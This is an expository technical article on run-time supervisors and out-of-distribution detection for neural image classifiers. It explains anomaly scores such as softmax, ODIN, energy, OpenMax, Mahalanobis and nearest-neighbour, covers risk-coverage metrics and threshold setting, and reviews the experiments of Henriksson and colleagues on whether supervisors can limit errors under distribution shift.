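# Can training data and network internals limit a neural network's errors when conditions change?

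## What does the hypothesis claim, and what would it mean to bound errors?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a camera image, to one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A well-trained network usually does well on new inputs that resemble its examples, but its accuracy can drop sharply on other inputs, often with no outward sign. Engineers who want to use neural networks in cars, aircraft or medicine have proposed adding a supervisor, a second component that monitors the network in operation and rejects inputs on which its output shouldn't be trusted. Researchers are still studying how far a supervisor can limit errors in conditions that the training data did not include, and whether anyone can guarantee a maximum for those errors is a harder question.

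An input passes through the network's layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in the last hidden layer are the network's features. The network uses them to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The network predicts the class with the largest p_k, and practitioners often read that value as the network's confidence.

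### How conditions change

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples are drawn from. It determines which inputs appear, how often, and with which correct labels. Developers commonly assume that the network will meet the same distribution in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. It may fail, for example, when a car that relies on the network first drives in winter. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one the network meets in use. An inlier is an input from the training distribution, and an outlier is an input from a different one.

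Shifts differ in whether they change the correct answers. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule linking an input x to its correct label y, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Pedestrians look darker, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Blurred cameras, unexpectedly thick fog, and shipping a car designed for American roads to Britain also cause covariate shifts. The network may still classify many such inputs correctly.

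In a new-class shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the network knows, so every prediction is wrong. An example would be a sign reader built for the European market that is given a Chinese traffic sign. Much of the literature classifies this as "semantic shift", a loosely defined term. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as any change in the distribution of labels, p(y), which also includes changes in how common the known classes are.

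Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change. Suppose a regulator moves one type of vehicle from the class "moped" to the class "motorcycle". The images and everything the network computes from them stay the same, so a supervisor that relies only on the inputs and the network cannot detect the change. Any claim about what such supervisors can do must therefore be limited to changes that show up in the inputs.

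A network's confidence sometimes falls on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing forces it to. Softmax has no option for "none of these", and its values add up to one even when the input is random noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for networks made of ReLUs, confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. ReLUs are units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. A network made of them divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and acts in each one as a linear formula plus a constant. As the multiplier grows, the input eventually enters one region and stays there, after which the gaps between the logits grow roughly in proportion to the multiplier. Raising the logits from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, for example,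 raises the leading class's softmax value from 0.73 to 0.99995.

The theorem needs only a mild condition, that no two classes share the same linear part within a region. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. They also showed that a different kind of network, built from functions that fade with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal values to all classes far from those examples. Overconfidence far from the data is therefore a property of a particular, very common design. A supervisor that uses only the softmax output will not detect this overconfidence, which is one reason to examine the training data and the network's internals as well.

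### The 2019 proposal

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) approaches the problem from automotive safety. Under ISO 26262, the standard for automotive software, developers rely on techniques such as source-code review, which make little sense for hundreds of millions of learned weights. The paper envisages a supervisor that continuously checks at run time whether the input resembles the training data. When it does not, the supervisor switches to a "safe-track", a simpler fallback built without machine learning. The fallback would do less than the network, but engineers could certify it by conventional means.

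The idea had a precedent in earlier work by Cristofer Englund, who co-wrote the paper, on a neural-network controller for the ink feed of a newspaper press. When the measured output differed too much from a model's prediction, a traditional controller took over and brought the press back into range. This check was possible because a press's true output can be measured. A classifier in a moving car has no correct answer to compare against, so its supervisor has to judge from the input and how the network processes it. Later literature mostly calls such a supervisor a run-time monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors by whether they check the specified operating conditions, the resemblance to the training data, or the model's behaviour.

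A fallback is useful only if the alarm comes early enough. In Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, the fallback is the driver, and a "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when the cameras are impaired. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has since begun a fuller engineering analysis and requested details of the system's capabilities, design and testing in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*.

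Henriksson and colleagues stated the hypothesis in one sentence of their 2019 paper's discussion section. They proposed that information from the training set, together with characteristics of the network, can "limit the number of erroneous predictions" when the environment differs from the one at training time. They did not test this directly. They asked how to support the evaluation of supervisors, and their experiments on two example supervisors illustrate a set of metrics and test cases.

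Designers may build a supervisor from what the network has learned, its training examples or both, provided that "bias from the outlier set is not introduced". The outlier set is the collection of foreign images that researchers use to represent unknown inputs when they test a supervisor. If a designer has adjusted the supervisor to those images, a good score on them reveals little about how it will handle other kinds of unknown input. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) later specified that a supervisor may use the training data, the current input and the network's activations, a list that does not include labels from the new conditions.

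### Three readings of "limit"

To limit errors can mean to keep them down, or to set a maximum. The difference matters a great deal to somebody who has to sign a safety case, and there is a further possibility in between. The hypothesis supports at least these readings:

- **Reduction.** The network makes fewer errors among the predictions that the supervisor accepts than it would make if every prediction went through.
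- **Estimation.** The training data and network internals yield a figure close to the true error rate in the new conditions.
- **Bounding.** They yield a figure that the true error rate will not exceed, at least with some stated probability.

None of these implies the next. A supervisor can cut errors by three quarters without anyone knowing how many remain. If the true error rate is 11%, 10% is a good estimate but fails as an upper bound. An upper bound of 60% may be valid but too loose to be useful.

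*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the difference between reducing errors and bounding them. The network classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and got 7.08% of the test images wrong. Gogulapati set an error target of 5% and used 1,000 labelled calibration images to find a rejection threshold whose statistical upper bound stayed within that target. With the entropy of the softmax values as the anomaly score, the rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were misclassified. The drop from 7.08% to 2.05% is a reduction measured on one test set. The bound is 5%, which the procedure guarantees with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration images. Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary distribution shift. It assumes that future images come from the same population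 as the calibration images, whereas the 2019 hypothesis concerns cases where they do not.

The wording of the hypothesis suggests that its proposers meant errors could be reduced. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson's doctoral thesis (2023), reported a reduced risk of misclassification across a series of experiments. But Henriksson also argues that safety engineers can use the trade-off between risk and coverage to keep a system within scenarios of acceptable risk. That claim is closer to a bound, and it would require the measured trade-off to carry over to the road.

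### Risk, coverage and AUROC

A supervisor gives each input an anomaly score s(x), a single number that is higher the less the input resembles the training data or the less trustworthy the prediction looks. It accepts the prediction if s(x) is at most some threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted inputs

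If the supervisor accepts nothing, risk is undefined. Lowering τ makes the supervisor stricter and reduces coverage. If the scores help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones, risk falls too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the ideal ordering, which gives the best possible curve by accepting every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a network with overall accuracy a, the ideal risk is zero up to coverage a and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c.

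The most common summary figure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of outliers rejected against the share of inliers rejected as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen inlier, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers also compute it with wrong predictions in place of outliers and correct ones in place of inliers, and the two versions can disagree. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022) defines the perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs its network gets wrong, whether or not they are outliers. Neither version of the AUROC depends on how common outliers or errors are, and neither fixes a threshold, so a high AUROC is compatible with almost any risk.

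Another popular figure, the "false positive rate at 95%", means different things in different papers. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, count outliers as positives, so their figure is the share of inliers rejected when the supervisor rejects 95% of outliers. Liang, Li and Srikant, who introduced the widely used supervisor ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), count inliers as positives, so theirs is the share of outliers accepted when the supervisor accepts 95% of inliers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition as Liang, Li and Srikant. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, names outliers as the positive class but sets the threshold at 95% of inliers. Lower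 is better in every case, so readers can't tell from the values alone which definition a paper uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a network meets 1,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers. It misclassifies 80 of the inliers. The outliers belong to new classes, so it gets all of them wrong. The supervisor rejects 900 outliers and 100 inliers, and 40 of those 100 inliers are errors. (The numbers are invented.)

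| | All inputs | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers, correct prediction | 920 | 60 | 860 |
| Inliers, wrong prediction | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Outliers, all wrong | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the supervisor, 1,080 of the 2,000 predictions are wrong, a risk of 54%. The supervisor accepts 1,000 predictions, or 50% coverage, and 140 of those are wrong, which lowers the risk to 14%. Only 920 of the 2,000 predictions are correct, so even a supervisor that ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one would accept 80 wrong ones at that coverage, a risk of 8%.

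Test sets with equal numbers of inliers and outliers are common in research and probably rare on the road. Let outliers now make up 1% of 10,000 inputs, and keep the rejection rates as they were: 90% of outliers, 10% of inliers. The supervisor raises 1,080 alarms, and only 90 of them are outliers. The other 990 are inliers, simply because there are so many inliers to reject. The precision of the alarms, meaning the share that are outliers, follows from Bayes' rule, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images:

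precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of outliers, T the rate at which the supervisor rejects outliers and F the rate at which it rejects inliers. With π = 0.01, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, precision is 8.3%. Real detectors also have lower precision when their targets are rare. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two pools of data in which its target made up at least 82% of the items. On a pool where the target made up 10.5% of the items, its precision was 18.3%.

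Some of the false alarms still prevent errors. At the same rates as before, 396 of the 990 rejected inliers have wrong predictions, so 486 of the 1,080 alarms, or 45%, stop an error. The other 594 trigger the fallback unnecessarily, and a driver who sees that many needless warnings may start to ignore them.

Risk also depends on the mix of inputs. When outliers are 1% of the inputs, the supervisor reduces risk from 8.9% to 4.6%. When they are 90%, as they might be after a lasting change in the environment, it reduces risk from 90.8% to 52%. The rejection rate can also change. If inliers and outliers are again equal in number, but the outliers are of a kind that the supervisor rejects only half the time, 540 of 1,400 accepted predictions are wrong, or 39%. The same supervisor, at the same threshold, reduces errors in every case, but the remaining risk ranges from 4.6% to 52%. Bounding that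 risk requires knowing how common outliers will be and how many of them the supervisor will miss, and both depend on the new conditions.

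## How do training data and network internals become a warning score?

A supervisor has to reduce each input to one anomaly score before it can apply a threshold. Some scores use only the network's output. Others compare a hidden layer's features with stored statistics from the training set. Still others ignore the classifier and use a separate model trained to represent what training inputs look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the scores that depend on a classifier into logit-based and feature-based families.

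Many papers define scores that are high for inliers, and the formulas below reverse the sign of those.

### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax value:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest softmax value, called the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline for later methods. In 2019 Henriksson and colleagues used one minus this value in the first of their two example supervisors. The score needs no stored data and has no parameters.

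Suppose a network with three classes computes the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The top probability is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94, and the anomaly score is about 0.06. With logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, the top probability would be 0.51 and the anomaly score 0.49.

A score of 0.06 does not mean a 6% chance of error. A supervisor only needs the score to rank inputs in roughly the right order. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%, but the score was still useful because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

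ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but changes how the network arrives at it. It divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A high temperature T pushes all the probabilities towards equality, and it can also change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. For example, inputs with logits (6, 3, 3) and (6, 4, −4) have top probabilities of 0.91 and 0.88 at T = 1, but 0.3340 and 0.3347 at T = 1,000. For large T and N classes, the top probability is approximately 1/N + (z_max − z_mean)/(N·T), so it depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits. At T = 1, the logits closest to the top one matter most.

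ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

The gradient ∇_x gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the top probability. ODIN moves every pixel by the small amount ε in that direction, runs the altered image through the network and takes one minus the new top probability as the anomaly score. The predicted class still comes from the original image. Liang, Li and Srikant observed that this change tends to raise the top probability more for inliers than for outliers, which makes their scores easier to tell apart. (Henriksson and colleagues later described the perturbation as hurting inliers more, but the formula raises the top probability rather than lowering it.) ODIN needs an extra backward and forward pass through the network for each image. It also has two parameters to choose, which were set to T = 1,000 and ε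 = 0.0012 in one experiment. The designers used outlier images to choose such values, which the 2019 condition rules out.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) yield exactly the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, retains that level:

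E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

With T = 1, the energies in this example are −4.07 and −14.07, so the first input counts as more anomalous, although softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities. The two scores are closely related, since the logarithm of the top probability equals E(x) + z_max. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which was an outlier. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer gap.

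Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of training examples. But the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it is identical for logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) and does not require familiar inputs to have low energy. Training may well lower their energy in practice, but only experiments can show how reliably.

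### Comparing an input with stored training data

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the network's output. It relies on the pattern across all the logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also produces fairly high logits for great white sharks and other large fish, but an artificial image optimised to trigger "hammerhead" may produce a high logit for that class without the rest of the pattern.

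The designer starts with the training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, the designer averages these images' logit vectors into a mean activation vector and measures each image's distance from it. The designer then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult chose the 20 largest. This gives a function F that rises from 0 to 1 as a distance goes from ordinary to extreme for that class.

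When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits and gives a weight to each of the top α classes (ten in the original experiments). For the class at rank i, with d_i the distance from the input's logits to the class mean, the weight is

w_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i)

OpenMax multiplies each of these logits by its weight and adds up what it has removed. The total becomes the logit of the unknown class, and a softmax over all the classes, including the new one, gives the final probabilities. (The algorithm as printed contains only the exponential part of the Weibull function. The accompanying text calls for the full cumulative function, as does the restatement in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017).)

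Suppose the input with logits 4, 1 and 0 lies so far from the mean of the top class that OpenMax gives that class a weight of 0.25 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The revised logits are 1, 1 and 0, and the unknown class gets a logit of 3. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.76, so OpenMax rejects the input, even though plain softmax gave the top class a probability of 0.94.

OpenMax also rejects inputs whose highest probability falls below a minimum. This second test is needed because an unfamiliar type of shark may produce a weak version of a known shark's pattern, which is too similar for the distance test to catch. To compare OpenMax with other methods, Henriksson and colleagues had to reduce its output to a single number. They passed each method's output vector through a softmax and used one minus the largest value, as they did for the baseline. They warned that the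 methods were designed to find one good threshold, not to work across the whole range of scores.

The Mahalanobis score works with features instead of logits. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training set, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The matrix records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. For an input with features h, the score is the squared distance to the closest class:

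s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where training examples vary little. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, and a class has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. These differ because 2 units is one standard deviation along the first axis and four along the second.

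This treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of the bell curve. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption as follows. If the features of every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the log density of class c would be a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Expanding that distance gives hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the same for every class, plus terms that are at most linear in h. The shared term cancels when one computes the probability of each class, leaving exactly the form of a softmax layer.

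A network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a trained network's features and found that they were not normally distributed within the classes. The calculation still illustrates what the output layer loses. The shared term, which grows as the features move far out in any direction, disappears from the class probabilities but remains in the Mahalanobis score.

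Lee and colleagues improved their results by shifting the input slightly towards the closest class, much as ODIN does, and by adding up weighted scores from several layers. Both additions have parameters, which they tuned on outliers or on adversarial images (images altered to mislead a network). In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied the distance to individual pixels of street scenes. They took its square root, gave each class its own covariance matrix, and measured distances between the network's output vectors. They computed each class's statistics from up to a million correctly classified training pixels.

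A nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. Sun and colleagues store the features of every training image, scaled so that each vector has length 1. They scale the new input's features in the same way, calculate its distance to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest distance as the anomaly score:

s(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z = h/‖h‖

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first keeps one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k from ten candidates, and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

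The method stores far more training data than the Mahalanobis score does. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, it stores 25.6 million numbers, compared with about 270,000 for ten class means and a covariance matrix. The search need not be slow, since Sun and colleagues point to approximate search tools that take milliseconds even on very large collections.

### Monitoring activations in more than the last layer

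Some monitors began as software testing tools. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) takes the list of values that a chosen set of neurons produces for an input, called its activation trace, and measures how much it differs from the traces of the training data. Testers can use this measure to choose varied test inputs, and a monitor can use it as an anomaly score.

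One version estimates how dense the training traces are around the new trace by placing a small bell-shaped curve on each stored trace and averaging the curves' heights at the new one. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of this density, so a low density gives a high score and marks the input as surprising. The formula in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) is the density itself, so low values mark surprising inputs, whereas *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes a scale on which higher means more surprising. The other version divides the distance to the closest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the closest example of any other class, so the score rises when an input lies far from the examples of its predicted class. Scoring a whole test set this way can be slow, but *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*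 (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) cut the time by up to 97% with an equivalent implementation.

SelfChecker, the system in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), compares a network's layers with each other. It uses the training data to estimate how each layer's features are distributed for each class. For a new input, it finds the class that each layer's features most resemble, which is the class under which they have the highest estimated density. If the classes from selected layers differ from the network's final prediction, SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests an alternative label. A configuration step selects the combination of layers that gives the most accurate alarms and suggestions on validation data.

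Henriksson and colleagues say SelfChecker was inspired by a finding that a network may reach the right answer in an earlier layer and then change it in the last one. SelfChecker therefore looks for signs of a wrong prediction, which can occur even when the input is familiar. It needs labelled validation images, but these can be inliers, so it is compatible with the 2019 condition.

It is hard to say in advance which layers to monitor. In a 2018 master's thesis cited by Henriksson and colleagues, Landgren and Tranheden monitored all the layers of a network. They found that the information in each layer varied with the network and the problem, and concluded that each network might need its own supervisor.

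### A separate model of the inputs

The second example supervisor in the 2019 paper did not use a classifier at all. Henriksson and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on simulated images of highway driving in sunny weather. This is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into a distribution over images. Training maximises the following quantity:

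L(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term of L(x) is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from its code. The second term penalizes codes that deviate from a fixed reference distribution p(z). L(x) is never higher than the log-likelihood of the image under the model, and the anomaly score is −L(x).

This "likelihood bound" limits how probable an image is according to the autoencoder, not how many errors a classifier makes. The autoencoder contains no information about whether a classifier would label the image correctly. Henriksson and colleagues left out risk and coverage for this supervisor because there was no classifier whose errors they could count. The approach still fits their proposal, since it draws on the training data. However, likelihood under the model can be a poor measure of familiarity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models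 assigned higher likelihoods to outliers than to inliers.

### Parameters and current practice

Every score needs a threshold. Many also have parameters that someone must set beforehand, and outlier images can influence each of these choices.

| Score | What it draws on | Choices besides the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Network output | None |
| ODIN | Network output, gradient at the input | Temperature, size of perturbation |
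| Energy | Logits | None if T = 1 |
| OpenMax | Logits, stored class means and Weibull fits | Number of extreme distances, number of top classes, minimum probability |
| Mahalanobis, basic form | Last-layer features, stored means and covariance | None |
| Mahalanobis, full form | Features and statistics from several layers | Size of perturbation, layer weights |
| Nearest neighbour | Features, stored features of training images | k |
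| Surprise adequacy | Activation traces, stored training traces | Which neurons; width of the curves in the density version |
| SelfChecker | Features of many layers, stored class densities | Combination of layers, width of the curves |
| Variational autoencoder | Input image, separate trained model | Design and training of the autoencoder |

Even a score without parameters depends on people's choices of network, training method and the score itself. If they chose the score over its rivals based on results with particular outliers, that choice introduced some outlier bias.

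The older scores remain in use. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called the maximum softmax probability a hard-to-beat general-purpose baseline, and four years later Li and colleagues still found it highly competitive. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares it with the energy score for classifying plant diseases, and applies energy to an already trained network simply by swapping the scoring function. Energy is also one of the established detectors in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the nearest-neighbour score.

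*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison among these sources, covered about 40 methods and found no single best one. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and outliers that resemble it, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.91 and the maximum softmax probability had 0.88. With the much larger ImageNet collection and its harder outliers, the nearest-neighbour score had 0.71 and the maximum softmax probability had 0.76. Two newer methods, ReAct and ASH, modify the features before the network computes its logits. They did very well on ImageNet but less well on CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues used validation outliers to tune many of the methods, so the results do not show what a designer could achieve with inliers alone.

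### Setting a threshold from inliers

A designer can set the threshold without outliers or labels. Suppose the designer has 1,000 images that resemble the training data but that the network did not train on. The designer computes their anomaly scores, sorts them from low to high and sets τ equal to the 950th. The supervisor then rejects the 50 images (5%) with higher scores. Both Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues set thresholds from inliers in this way.

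The threshold should be set using images held out from training, because a network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Scores on the training examples would be too low, and so would the threshold. With the nearest-neighbour score, each training image would also match its own features in the store, at distance zero.

For new images from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate is 5.1%, averaged over possible sets of held-out images. When a new image's score is ranked with the 1,000 held-out scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places. In 51 of those places it exceeds the 950th held-out score, and the image is rejected. With any one held-out set, the long-run rate will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5.1%.

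The argument fails once conditions change, because the new score no longer has an equal chance of landing in each place. Fog might raise the scores so much that the same threshold rejects 40% of the images, including many that the network would have classified correctly. A shift could also lower the scores, and then the supervisor would raise fewer alarms even if the network made no fewer errors.

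A 5% false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how many errors the supervisor misses, even among inliers. Measuring that would require labels for the held-out images. Henriksson and colleagues suggest starting from safety requirements instead, such as a risk of at most 15% and coverage of at least 50%, and then searching for a threshold that meets them. This method accounts for errors when setting the threshold, but only errors on labeled data.

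The supervisor misses outliers that score at or below τ, and the share it misses can't be estimated from the held-out inliers. If one kind of outlier scores above τ nine times out of ten, the supervisor misses 10% of them, but it misses 95% of another kind whose scores have the same distribution as the inliers'. The designer would have computed the same τ in both cases. When Bendale and Boult considered rejecting inputs by distance alone, they found an absolute threshold difficult to calibrate because the right value depends on the "unknown unknowns".

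## How did the hypothesis fare in its proposers' own experiments?

Henriksson and colleagues tried out supervisors in a series of experiments between 2019 and 2023, starting with small photographs and ending with street scenes from several countries. Most of the supervisors reduced errors. How far they did so varied with the outliers, the network and even the stage of training, and the network's own accuracy was a poor guide to it. (Preprints of three of the papers appeared late, in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The years used from here on are those of first publication.)

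### Two example supervisors, 2019

In their 2019 framework paper, Henriksson and colleagues proposed six test cases and seven metrics, and ran three of the cases as examples. For the first case, they trained VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 until it classified 91.9% of the test images correctly. They then mixed the 10,000 test images with 10,000 outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and scored every image with Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline.

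The AUROC was 0.857. At a threshold that rejected 5% of inliers, the supervisor detected only 28% of outliers. To detect 95% of outliers, it had to reject about 57% of inliers (calculated from the precision given in the paper).

Henriksson and colleagues counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, so without a supervisor the risk on the mixed set was 54%. The supervisor could bring it back to the original 8.1%, but only by cutting coverage to 22.6%. A perfect supervisor would have achieved the same risk at 50% coverage. To remove enough wrong predictions, the supervisor rejected more than half of the network's 9,190 correct ones.

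Some errors remained even at the strictest threshold, because a few of the images with the lowest anomaly scores had wrong predictions. Henriksson and colleagues concluded that the softmax values did not reflect the true chance of being correct, and pointed out that the AUROC alone would have hidden this. The way they counted errors may explain some of those that remained. Tiny ImageNet contains some of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, but if the network labelled a Tiny ImageNet cat "cat", they still counted it as an error.

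The other two cases used the variational autoencoder trained on simulated sunny highways. The outliers were the highway test images with fog added in one case and 488 images of city driving in the other. The AUROC was 1 in both cases, but a plot of the scores showed that the city images scored much closer to the unaltered highway images than the foggy images did.

The test had no classifier, so these perfect results measure novelty detection rather than error detection. A supervisor that rejects every foggy image gets an AUROC of 1 no matter how many of those images a classifier would have got right.

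### Supervisors at different stages of training, 2019 to 2021

Developers spend most of their effort making the network more accurate, so it would help them if this also improved the supervisor. In a second paper from 2019, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16 and DenseNet, a network with many more connections between its layers, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network three times, making more use each time of standard techniques that help a network generalise. After every ten passes through the training set (epochs), they saved a snapshot of the network and tested it with two supervisors, the softmax baseline and OpenMax.

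With Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set, the AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. But under very strict rejection, the supervisors missed more outliers with the most accurate snapshots than with earlier ones. Henriksson and colleagues attributed this to the overlap between the two collections and to overfitting, in which a network adapts to peculiarities of its training examples and becomes overconfident on new images. They added that a low miss rate would probably matter more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical system.

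The extended study of 2021 added ODIN as a third supervisor, two variants of the Wide ResNet (WRN) network, and two outlier sets: photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection, and images of random noise. Henriksson and colleagues saved 21 versions of each of the four networks. They chose the parameters of ODIN and OpenMax by AUROC on the outlier sets, which is hard to reconcile with the condition they set in 2019. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the three supervisors for the most accurate saved version of each network.

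| Network | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.06–0.33 |
| WRN-28 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.96–1.00 |
| WRN-40 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.84–0.88 |

The link between accuracy and AUROC held on Tiny ImageNet. On SVHN, only the worst results improved steadily as accuracy rose, and on noise there was no clear pattern. DenseNet had the best results overall, although both Wide ResNets were slightly more accurate.

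Many of the most accurate snapshots differed in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but their AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on SVHN. Poorly chosen parameters might explain some of this variation for ODIN and OpenMax, but the softmax baseline has no parameters and varied too. Henriksson and colleagues called the finding worrisome because nothing in the training setup indicated which snapshot would separate outliers better. A supervisor's test results therefore apply to one exact set of weights and may not hold after the next round of training.

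VGG16 failed badly on noise. With ODIN its AUROC was 0.055, meaning the supervisor ranked the images almost completely backwards. OpenMax did about as badly (0.06), and the softmax baseline reached 0.33. According to Henriksson and colleagues, the noise activated the network more strongly than its training images did, so it was mistaken for genuine input. Less accurate snapshots of VGG16 (85 to 92%) did not have this problem, so a developer who kept only the most accurate version would have chosen one that failed on noise. Reversing the scores would have fixed the result on noise but ruined it on photographs, and a developer without noise images to test on would not have noticed the problem.

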